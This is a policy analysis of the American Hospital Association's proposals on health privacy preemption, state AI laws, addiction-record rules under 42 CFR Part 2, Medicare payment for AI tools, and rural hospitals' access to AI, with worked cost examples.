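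Minnesota requires patients' consent for some releases that HIPAA allows without it, according to Lathrop GPM's *Minnesota Department of Health Seeking Public Input on Patient Impact and Costs*. The system's lawyers would have to decide whether moving records to a central database counts as a release, and whether the form patients signed at admission covers it. With some exceptions, California restricts electronically sharing identifiable abortion records with people and organizations in other states. The system might remove those records before sending the rest.

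If 80% of the Minnesota patients have signed a form that covers the project, the system loses 12,000 patients, or 6% of the total. This would hardly matter if the missing patients resembled the others. But suppose that 10% of the patients who signed return within 30 days, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The true rate in Minnesota is then

(48,000 × 0.10 + 12,000 × 0.20) ÷ 60,000 = 0.12, or 12%.

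The system's data show a rate of only 10%, so it may plan too little follow-up care. The AHA wrote that "data drives algorithmic validity," and this example supports that claim, although the harm depends more on which patients are missing from the data than on how many.

The system could avoid the problem by removing everything that identifies patients, since HIPAA does not restrict the disclosure of de-identified data. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* warns that someone may still be able to re-identify patients by combining several data sets. Removing names from thousands of free-text notes is also laborious. An easier way to test the model is for each hospital to run it on its own patients and send headquarters only the number of correct and incorrect predictions. The records never leave the state, so most rules about sharing them should not apply. Hospitals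 can also train a model this way, but that takes more technical skill.

### The AHA's evidence that state laws impede AI

The American Hospital Association wanted Congress to enact "a full HIPAA preemption provision." It called HIPAA "more than sufficient" to protect privacy and said varying state laws only add costs and complications. It also said these laws make it harder for providers to use a common electronic record and to develop and deploy AI. The AHA cited no source in this part of the letter. It did not name any state law, estimate what hospitals spend on compliance, or describe an AI project that a state law had delayed or stopped.

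Minnesota provides some evidence of cost. The state added its consent requirement in 1991, before HIPAA existed, according to *Minnesota's Health Records Act* (Hopkins, 2018). An estimate accompanying the Minnesota Department of Health's *Impacts and Costs of the Minnesota Health Records Act* (2017) puts the cost of handling consents at $800,000 to $1.5 million a year. This includes obtaining and storing the forms, training staff and reviewing policies, but not delayed treatment and repeated tests, which could cost more.

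In 2012, Allina Health studied record exchange at four Minneapolis-area emergency departments over six months. *Modernizing the MN Health Records Act will help reduce health care costs*, which argues for loosening the law, reports that information arrived in time in fewer than 2% of visits. Even so, the shared records prevented 560 duplicate procedures. Staff regularly had trouble getting the consent that Minnesota requires. These numbers are good evidence for sharing records faster, but they don't show how often the consent rule, rather than poor technology, kept records from arriving in time.

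Hospitals elsewhere seem to have had more trouble with technology than with privacy laws. *Successes and Barriers of Health Information Exchange Participation Across Hospitals* surveyed 40 hospitals in South Carolina in 2020. Thirteen named privacy laws as a barrier to exchanging records. Twenty-seven had trouble finding other providers' contact information, and 26 had trouble exchanging records between different vendors' software. The sample is small and from one state, but it suggests that many hospitals would still struggle to pool their data even if every state followed HIPAA exactly.

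All of this evidence concerns ordinary care before generative AI became common. Hospitals rarely announce the projects they abandon, so the AHA may be right that state laws have blocked useful AI projects, but it could have asked its members for examples.

### The case for stricter state laws

An early draft of HIPAA's privacy rule would have required patients' consent for treatment and certain other purposes, but HHS dropped that requirement, as Lathrop GPM recounts. Minnesota's law gives patients a choice that HIPAA does not guarantee. For example, a patient might be happy for a cardiologist to see an old psychiatric diagnosis but not want it in a training database that several companies can access.

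The dangers also differ from state to state. Since the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, an abortion that is legal in California may be a crime in another state. HIPAA permits disclosures to law enforcement under certain conditions. In 2024 HHS restricted disclosures of reproductive health records for investigations into lawful care, but a federal judge in Texas struck down most of that rule in June 2025. California's own restrictions stayed in force because they did not depend on the federal rule. This is a strong argument against a single standard, because patients in every state would lose protection whenever a court or a new administration weakened it.

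Many states also have rules for mental health, HIV and genetic information, often requiring written consent and forbidding the recipient to share the data further, according to Accountable's *Which State Laws Are More Stringent Than HIPAA?*. Disclosing mental health records can harm patients in ways that disclosing most lab results can't. Someone who fears that an employer or relative will learn about a psychiatric illness may tell a therapist less or not go at all. That leaves records incomplete, so an AI system trained on them would also have a validity problem, which preemption would worsen.

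The AHA's request could also conflict with its complaint that some AI companies hold patients' data without having to follow HIPAA. Accountable explains that Nevada regulates consumer health data outside HIPAA and requires consent for certain uses. If Congress preempted state health privacy laws broadly, it might remove one of the few rules that already apply to those companies. Congress could avoid this by overriding state laws only for organizations that HIPAA covers.

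A broad preemption law could also end state rights unrelated to withholding data, such as a patient's right to faster copies of records. The AHA did not say which state laws "full" preemption should leave in place. Congress could reduce costs without removing protections by having HHS publish a list of state requirements, or by creating a standard electronic consent form that satisfies all of them.

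### State laws on AI itself

State privacy laws affect AI through the data it uses. States have also passed a growing number of laws on AI itself, which the AHA's preemption request leaves alone. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts more than 280 health AI bills in state legislatures in the first half of 2026. States had enacted 33 of these by the end of July, as Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported. Some of them limit insurers' use of AI. The rest deal mostly with these subjects:

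- Chatbots: eleven states passed twelve laws, most of which require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Ten of the laws require chatbots to detect signs of self-harm or another mental health crisis and respond, for example by referring the user to a crisis line.
- Therapy: Colorado and Maine let therapists use AI for administrative or supplementary support, but not to make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically on its own.
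- Recording visits: Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. In Maine, therapists must also get consent and explain how the company will store the recording, whether it will use it for training, and when it will delete it.
- Supervised experiments: Utah can relax its rules for companies that test AI under state oversight, and Connecticut is planning a similar program.

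The rules on recording affect hospitals most directly. The federal frameworks on the AHA's list include no such rules, so patients in Louisiana now have a right that patients in most other states lack. Telling all patients about its note-writing assistant would cost a multistate hospital system little and might be its simplest option.

Utah's experiment is a better example of what states can learn from each other. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, check renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterward, and then review a sample of 5–10% each month. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had not been consulted, called for Utah to suspend the program. State officials refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Other states will have better evidence for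 allowing such tools if the later phases go well, and any harm will be limited to Utah.

The disadvantage is that companies have to follow many different rules. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that hospitals should expect a patchwork of state rules for the next one to two years. He warned that companies facing 50 sets of requirements might decide smaller states were "not worth it." That would be a loss for patients in those states, though Tanner's report of his remarks gives no example of a company that has withdrawn.

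States have also loosened some of their rules. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026. The new law exempts most organizations covered by HIPAA, except when they use automated tools to make employment decisions or decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance. It also exempts devices regulated by the FDA. Hospitals in Colorado therefore got much of the relief that a federal override would have given them.

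### The federal effort to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety and states' own use of AI.

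A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so the order relies on lawsuits, funding and pressure. So far it has achieved little beyond Colorado. In April the company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court put enforcement on hold. Colorado replaced the law before the court had decided whether it was constitutional. The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason, because the governor had wanted changes since he signed the original. Manatt Health reported over the summer that the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list, which was due in March.

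On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already preempts state AI laws that conflict with it. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have deterred states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found them regulating AI more and more often six months later.

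Only Congress can settle the matter, and by late November it had passed no law to do so. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The leading one is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives of both parties introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the organizations that use AI, so a hospital in Rhode Island would still have to tell patients about its note-writing assistant.

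The bill may also change. On November 19 one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption," under which stricter state laws would survive, as they already do under HIPAA's privacy rule. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which makes this version more likely. Congress may therefore soon adopt for AI the approach that the AHA wants it to abandon for privacy.

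None of these federal measures would do much about the AHA's own complaint. Minnesota's consent requirement applies whether a hospital sends records to an AI company or faxes them to another doctor, so it isn't an AI law. Even if the administration won every case against state AI laws, the hospital system in the example would face the same consent problem.

### How Part 2 protects addiction records

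The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 2 protects records of treatment for substance use disorder (SUD), the medical term for addiction to alcohol or other drugs. It applies in every state, in addition to HIPAA. Congress passed the first laws behind it in the early 1970s. According to HHS, confidentiality addresses the concern that discrimination and fear of prosecution keep people from entering treatment. A patient who tells a doctor about using heroin, for example, may be admitting a crime.

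Part 2 applies to federally assisted programs that hold themselves out as providing SUD diagnosis, treatment or referral, as Manatt's *Time to Update Your Notice of Privacy Practices* explains. This usually includes methadone clinics but not general emergency departments that treat overdoses, unless they have a unit or staff that specialize in addiction. A hospital may therefore hold two records of the same addiction under different rules.

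For decades these rules were much stricter than HIPAA. A patient generally had to give specific written consent before a program could share a record, even for treatment, and the recipient usually couldn't pass it on without further consent. In March 2020, Congress used the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, to order HHS to bring Part 2 closer to HIPAA. HHS issued the resulting rule in February 2024 and gave organizations until February 16, 2026, to comply.

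A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Hospitals and other HIPAA-covered organizations that receive the records can share them under HIPAA's rules. HHS also applied HIPAA's penalties and breach-notification duties to Part 2. OCR now enforces Part 2 under a program announced three days before the compliance deadline, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Compliance Deadline for Part 2 Final Rule*.

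The main remaining differences are these:

| Question | HIPAA | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program need consent to share records for treatment? | No | Yes, except in emergencies, but one consent can cover all future treatment |
| Can someone use the records in legal proceedings against the patient? | Sometimes, in response to a subpoena or court order | Only with the patient's specific consent or a court order that meets Part 2's requirements |
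| Does information about consent have to accompany the record? | No | Yes, when the program shares it with consent |

Under the privacy rules for addiction treatment records, a counselor who keeps separate notes analyzing a session now needs separate consent to share them, much as HIPAA requires for psychotherapy notes.

### Whether to end the special rules

The AHA told HHS that the remaining requirements prevent hospitals from combining addiction care with other care and can limit addiction treatment providers' use of AI. The best argument for its position is safety. Methadone can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, especially when taken with certain other drugs. If a patient's methadone clinic hasn't shared its records, the hospital's software for checking prescriptions may not warn the doctor. A model that predicts overdoses would also be less reliable if it couldn't learn from the records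 of people treated for addiction.

However, the AHA understated how much the 2024 rule changed Part 2. It wrote that the regulations "require separate maintenance" of SUD records, but the 2024 rule expressly states that organizations don't have to segregate or segment them. The AHA has a practical point, because a hospital that receives a subpoena must still know which records have extra protection. The hospital could label those records and let doctors and software see them alongside the rest of a patient's records.

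The AHA sent its letter only a week after the compliance deadline. Although some organizations had adopted the changes earlier, it was too soon to know how many patients would sign the new consent or how well record systems would handle it. If nearly all patients sign, most of the AHA's problem will disappear without a new law. If many refuse, the AHA will have better evidence that data are missing, but Congress will also have more reason to think patients want the protection.

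Patient advocates, including the Legal Action Center, have long argued that people can lose jobs, housing or custody of their children when others learn of their treatment. Suppose a mother is taking methadone and her former husband sues for custody. Under HIPAA, a hospital can sometimes answer a subpoena from his lawyer without a court order if the lawyer shows that he or she tried to notify the mother. Under Part 2, the former husband needs her consent or a court order, which a judge can grant only after weighing his reasons against the harm to her and to treatment. She might avoid treatment if she thought her records could make her lose custody.

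Concern about employers is a weaker reason to keep Part 2, because HIPAA already forbids hospitals, in most cases, from telling an employer about a patient's treatment without the patient's permission. Part 2 still reduces the number of organizations that have the record and could leak it. In the CARES Act, Congress also told HHS to write rules against discrimination based on these records, but HHS left them out of the 2024 rule, so the records became easier to share before those protections were in place.

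Fears of prosecution are still current. Awanyai, of the law firm Sheppard Mullin, pointed to increased law enforcement activity as a reason to follow the new protections carefully.

AI adds another risk inside the hospital. If a patient's records show a past opioid addiction, a model may flag the patient as likely to misuse painkillers. A doctor may then undertreat their pain after surgery, and the patient may never find out why. Such a model could also prevent overdoses, but hospitals would need to test whether it harmed people in recovery before giving it more of their records.

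Congress could address the AHA's strongest argument by dropping the consent requirement for treatment while keeping the limits on using the records in legal proceedings. The prescription software could then warn a doctor about the mother's methadone, and her former husband would still need a court order to use it against her. Some patients would object to losing control over which doctors know about their addiction. A right to opt out could protect them, but some data would then be missing.

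## Medicare payment for AI tools

Even with uniform privacy laws, hospitals would have to buy AI software and pay people to run it. The AHA told HHS that inadequate payment had left many hospitals without the money to do so. It asked that Medicare count more of the costs of AI when setting rates, without CMS cutting payments for other services to cover the increase. Current law makes it hard to grant both requests.

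### Four ways Medicare treats an AI tool

Traditional Medicare has no single price for AI. Payment depends on where the patient receives care and whether the tool has a billing code.

| Situation | What Medicare pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stay | One payment for the whole stay, plus a temporary add-on for a few new technologies | Software that flags urgent findings on CT scans |
| Hospital outpatient visit | A separate payment, if CMS has given the tool's code a rate | Software that measures plaque in heart arteries |
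| Doctor's service | A fee for the procedure code | Software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage |
| No code for the tool | Nothing extra, because the tool counts as overhead | Note-writing assistants and most sepsis alerts |

CMS pays hospitals a single amount for each inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness, as the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* explains. The hospital therefore keeps the savings if an AI tool helps a patient go home a day earlier, but bears the cost if the tool only makes the stay more expensive.

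The new technology add-on payment covers part of the cost for the first two or three years. Medicare pays 65% of either the technology's cost or the amount by which the stay's cost exceeds the standard payment, whichever is less. Suppose the standard payment is $20,000 and the stay cost $23,000, including $1,000 for AI. The hospital gets an extra $650. If the stay cost $19,000 with the same tool, the hospital gets nothing extra.

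In August, Aidoc announced that CMS had approved an add-on payment for its software that sorts CT scans by urgency, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). Other companies may find these payments harder to get. The consulting firm Health Policy Alternatives (2026) reported that CMS is ending the alternative pathway to them. That pathway spared some products, such as those the FDA had designated as breakthrough devices, from showing that they substantially improve care. Requiring this evidence for extra money seems reasonable because so few AI devices have been tested on patient outcomes, although it will favor companies that can afford trials.

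### Following the money for a heart scan

Plaque analysis is one of the few AI services with its own code and a substantial payment. The software measures fatty deposits in the arteries from a CT scan of the heart. For 2026, CMS assigned the service, code 75577, to a payment group with a rate of $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). The group is for new services that cost between $901 and $1,000, and CMS pays the midpoint, so the rate is a rough estimate of what the service costs.

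Suppose a 70-year-old woman with chest pain has the scan as an outpatient and meets Medicare's conditions for the analysis. The hospital sends her images to the software company, which returns its measurements. If the company charges $750, a figure chosen only for illustration, the money works out like this, before any deductible or local adjustment:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medicare pays the hospital 80% | $760.40 |
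| The patient or her supplementary insurance pays 20% | $190.10 |
| The hospital receives | $950.50 |
| The hospital pays the software company | $750.00 |
| The hospital keeps, to cover its other costs | $200.50 |

A doctor also interprets the result and bills for that work under the physician fee schedule. Medicare assigns each service a number of relative value units and multiplies that number by a dollar amount called the conversion factor, which is $33.40 for most doctors in 2026. Medicare would pay about $50 for an interpretation worth 1.5 units.

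If the same woman were an inpatient, Medicare would not pay the hospital separately for the analysis unless the product had an add-on payment. The hospital would also get nothing extra for software that only marked the plaque on the radiologist's screen and had no billing code. Companies therefore have a good reason to sell their software as a separate test, even when it would be more useful as a feature of the scanner.

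### The costs the AHA wants counted

The American Hospital Association called the existing Medicare payments "narrowly defined" and said they do not cover many of the costs of AI. It listed maintenance, cybersecurity insurance, software and storage fees, and the time clinicians spend checking the output, but did not estimate any of these costs.

Software and storage costs are the easiest to justify because hospitals can show CMS the invoices. Turning an invoice into a price per patient is harder. If a hospital pays $60,000 a year for a subscription and uses the software on 600 patients, each use costs $100. A smaller hospital that pays the same but has only 60 suitable patients spends $1,000 on each. A national rate of $100 would leave the smaller hospital $54,000 short, while a rate of $1,000 would give the larger one a profit of $540,000.

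Paying for time spent checking AI output needs more care. The plaque code already pays for a doctor's interpretation, so adding the same minutes to the hospital's rate would pay for them twice. CMS would also have to consider the time AI saves, which the AHA did not mention when it asked HHS to count checking time. If a tool saves a radiologist four minutes per scan and takes one minute to check, the net saving is three minutes.

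The case for paying for maintenance is stronger, at least for monitoring, because hospitals have little financial reason to collect the data that manufacturers need. A flat annual payment would suit this work better than a higher price per use, since testing a tool takes about the same time however many patients it is used on. But the AHA also wants vendors to do much of the testing. If vendors include that work in their prices, Medicare shouldn't pay hospitals for it again.

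For cybersecurity insurance, the AHA pointed out that the physician fee schedule already has a component for malpractice premiums. The comparison is imperfect because malpractice premiums differ by specialty, so CMS can work out that surgery should carry a larger share than dermatology. A cybersecurity policy covers a hospital's whole network, which makes it hard to work out how much of the premium is for its plaque software.

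### How a new payment becomes a cut

Budget neutrality is the legal requirement that higher Medicare payments for some services be offset by lower payments for others. Under the physician fee schedule, it applies when changes would raise or lower annual spending by more than $20 million. A similar requirement applies when CMS changes the relative rates for outpatient services.

Suppose Medicare spends $100 billion a year on outpatient care. CMS creates an AI payment of $1,000, and hospitals use it 500,000 times, which costs $500 million. To keep the total at $100 billion, CMS must reduce every other payment by 0.5%. The effect on two hospitals might be:

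| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Other outpatient payments before the change | $400 million | $20 million |
| Loss from the 0.5% cut | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Uses of the AI tool | 4,000 | 0 |
| New payments for AI | $4 million | $0 |
| Net change, before paying the vendor | Gain of $2 million | Loss of $100,000 |

The small hospital helps pay for a tool it doesn't have. If CMS then counted the AHA's extra costs and raised the AI payment to $1,200, the cut would grow to 0.6% and the small hospital would lose $120,000. The AHA can get both of its requests only if Congress adds money or waives the offset, and the AHA didn't propose either in its letter.

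Congress made such an exception in 2003, when it exempted inpatient add-on payments from budget neutrality. As a result, Aidoc's add-on doesn't lower what Medicare pays for other hospital stays. A similar exemption for outpatient AI would protect payments for other services, but taxpayers and Medicare patients would have to cover the cost.

Budget neutrality has already affected hospitals on a much larger scale. From 2018 to 2022, CMS paid many hospitals less for drugs bought through the federal 340B discount program and raised payments for other outpatient services to compensate. The AHA sued, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled the cuts unlawful. CMS repaid the hospitals. It is now recovering the $7.8 billion it had added to other payments, according to the Wisconsin Hospital Association's *OPPS PR 2027 Payment Rule Brief* (2026), and in July it proposed to recover the money faster.

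### Whether Medicare underpays hospitals

The AHA wrote that Medicare paid hospitals 83 cents for every dollar they spent on its patients in 2023, leaving them more than $100 billion short. Those figures come from the AHA's own analysis of its annual survey. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent body that advises Congress, found a smaller shortfall. In its March 2025 report, it put hospitals' margin on traditional Medicare patients at about −13% for 2023.

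The two numbers use different denominators. A margin of −13% means that a hospital spent $1.13 for each dollar Medicare paid:

1 ÷ 1.13 = 0.88, or about 88 cents per dollar of cost.

The AHA's figure of 83 cents is equivalent to a margin of about −20%. Its shortfall of 17 cents is about 40% larger than MedPAC's 12 cents, probably partly because MedPAC counts only the costs that Medicare's rules allow.

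MedPAC also doesn't accept that a loss proves Medicare pays too little. Hospitals that kept their costs relatively low while providing good care came close to breaking even. Medicare's payments exceed the extra cost of treating one more patient, so hospitals still gain by admitting people on Medicare. MedPAC has long argued that some hospitals have high costs because generous payments from private insurers reduce the pressure to economize. Even so, it recommended raising hospital rates for 2026 by one percentage point more than current law provides. The AHA was therefore right that Medicare pays hospitals too little, but it probably overstated the shortfall.

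The AHA added, citing the American Medical Association, that doctors' Medicare pay has fallen 33% since 2001 after inflation. That figure measures the rate for a given service. Their total Medicare income also depends on how many services they provide and which ones.

A general shortfall is a reason to raise all hospital payments. It gives little reason to pay more for AI in particular, because a hospital that loses money on Medicare already has a strong incentive to buy software that cuts its costs. The shortfall matters more for tools that improve care without saving the hospital money, such as one that finds a slow-growing cancer early. Another hospital or insurer may get those savings years later.

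### The case against paying for each use

In the Federal Register notice that asked for comments, HHS had criticized fee-for-service payment, in which Medicare pays for each service separately. It wrote of "inherent flaws in legacy payment systems" and of "massive spending bubbles" on items whose value didn't justify the cost. It suggested that an insurer responsible for a person's long-term health costs would want to promote the most valuable treatments.

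Skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, fit HHS's description of a bubble, though HHS did not name an example. CMS has reported that Medicare's spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. AI could be even easier to overuse, since running software on one more scan costs almost nothing. In the plaque example, a hospital that doubled its analyses from 1,000 to 2,000 a year would keep another $200,500 toward its costs, whether or not the additional patients benefited.

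HHS's alternative has problems too. Its argument about insurers was explicitly hypothetical. People can change Medicare Advantage plans every year, so a plan that pays for AI to prevent heart failure ten years from now may only save a competitor money. Plans can also save money sooner by refusing care.

Some tools may need no extra payment. A note-writing assistant might cost $3,600 a year per doctor. If it frees enough time for one more $100 visit a week, it brings in $4,500 over 45 weeks. The AHA listed greater appointment capacity among the benefits of these assistants. If doctors use the time to go home earlier instead, the hospital gets no new revenue, though it may save money later because fewer of them quit.

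CMS now assumes that doctors get faster over time. For 2026, it cut the work value of nearly all services that aren't based on time by 2.5%, and it will repeat the calculation every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that CMS's reasons include advances in technology. New codes for 2026 are exempt. The cut is based on general productivity, so a radiologist who has no AI takes the same cut as one who reads twice as fast with it. Doctors therefore have a reason to adopt tools that save time, but they can't expect to keep all of the savings.

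### What CMS plans for 2027

In its 2026 outpatient rule, CMS asked for ideas on paying for software, as HFMA's *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary* (2025) shows. In July 2026 it proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service." The category would cover programs whose algorithms turn a patient's data into a diagnosis, a risk score or treatment advice, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*.

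The proposal covered 36 codes. CMS would move 21 of them from ordinary payment groups to new technology groups, at close to their 2026 rates, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), which called the policy a "holding pen." The American College of Radiology's *CY2027 HOPPS Proposed Rule ACR Detailed Summary* noted that one of the codes is for 3D printing services. The plaque code was already in a new technology group. A sepsis score seems to fit the general definition, but with only 36 codes on the list, most hospital AI would still be overhead.

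The proposal would give companies steadier prices while CMS works out a permanent method. It would not settle how to value software that costs a lot to develop and very little to run. CMS would also keep rates it set before it knew much about those costs.

CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November. It had proposed to raise rates by 2.4%, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), but the final increase was smaller. Muoio (2026) reported in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that the agency had softened the changes hospitals opposed but kept them largely intact.

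Doctors did worse, with the conversion factor due to fall from $33.40 to $32.63 in January, a cut of 2.31%, as Kent explains in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. The cuts are steeper than CMS proposed in July, according to Landi (2026) in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*. They result not from AI but from the expiry of a one-year 2.5% increase at the end of 2026, which by itself would lower the factor by about 2.4%. Providers said the cuts would further destabilize the sector, Halleman (2026) reported in *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027*. The cuts will make it harder to persuade providers to give up more money for AI codes that many of them don't use.

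When CMS Administrator Mehmet Oz announced the physician rule, he said fee-for-service had "rewarded volume over value." The agency is expanding several programs that pay for results. None is specific to AI, but each could make AI worth buying without a new billing code.

The largest is for accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than expected. CMS reported that 75% of the 476 organizations in its main program earned a total of $4.1 billion this way in 2024, while Medicare saved about $2.5 billion after those payments. If an organization used AI to find patients at risk of a hospital stay and prevented some of those stays, it could keep part of the savings. CMS will raise the share that eligible organizations keep.

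The Ambulatory Specialty Model starts in January 2027 and is mandatory for selected specialists. It covers heart failure and low back pain, and rewards specialists who catch worsening conditions early and avoid unnecessary hospital stays, according to RISE Health's *6 things to know about the 2026 physician payment final rule*.

ACCESS, which CMS announced in December 2025, comes closest to paying technology companies for outcomes. It is a voluntary ten-year model planned to start in July 2026. Participants get regular payments for using technology to manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. They earn the full amount only if enough patients reach measurable goals, so a company would have no reason to make its AI send more messages or order more tests unless these helped patients.

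CMS would still have difficulty telling what the AI achieved. People often join a blood pressure program just after an unusually high reading, and their next reading would probably be lower even without treatment. Companies may also look for patients who are likely to improve. CMS would need to compare participants with similar patients outside the program. Paying for outcomes also works poorly for software that detects brain bleeding, because a single hospital has too few cases to tell whether the tool affected patients' outcomes. Medicare will probably need separate payments for some of these tools and outcome payments for others.

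### Rural hospitals

The AHA argued that rural areas lack the broadband, staff and money to benefit from AI. It cited a 2020 report in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that more than 22% of rural Americans had no access to a basic fixed broadband connection, compared with 1.5% in urban areas. The FCC has since adopted a faster standard, and in 2024 it reported that almost 28% of rural Americans lacked access to a connection that met it.

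Both figures describe connections where people live, not in hospitals, so they matter for an app that monitors heart failure at home but not for a sepsis alert on a ward. The AHA proposes training and possible grants to help patients use digital tools, which would do little for a hospital that can't afford the alert.

Independent hospitals use predictive AI far less than hospitals in larger systems, which suggests money and staff matter more than broadband. A small hospital in a large system can use software, contracts and experts that the system already pays for.

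Many of the smallest rural hospitals are "critical access hospitals." Medicare generally pays them 101% of their allowable costs for Medicare patients instead of the usual rates. If such a hospital spends $100,000 a year on AI and traditional Medicare patients account for 40% of its use, Medicare covers roughly $40,000. The AHA's cost factors would change little here, because Medicare already pays its share of licenses, storage and insurance. The hospital still has to cover the other $60,000 and find someone to install the software and check that it works.

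The AHA did not mention the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in 2025. It gives states $50 billion over five years, and they may spend some of it on AI and other technology. The money could pay for equipment, training and shared technical staff. But the same law cut Medicaid by far more, and KFF estimated that federal Medicaid spending in rural areas would fall by $137 billion over ten years. Hospitals would still have to pay for software subscriptions after the grants end in 2030. A state could get more lasting value from the grants by negotiating one contract for all its small hospitals and hiring a team to test the tools for them.
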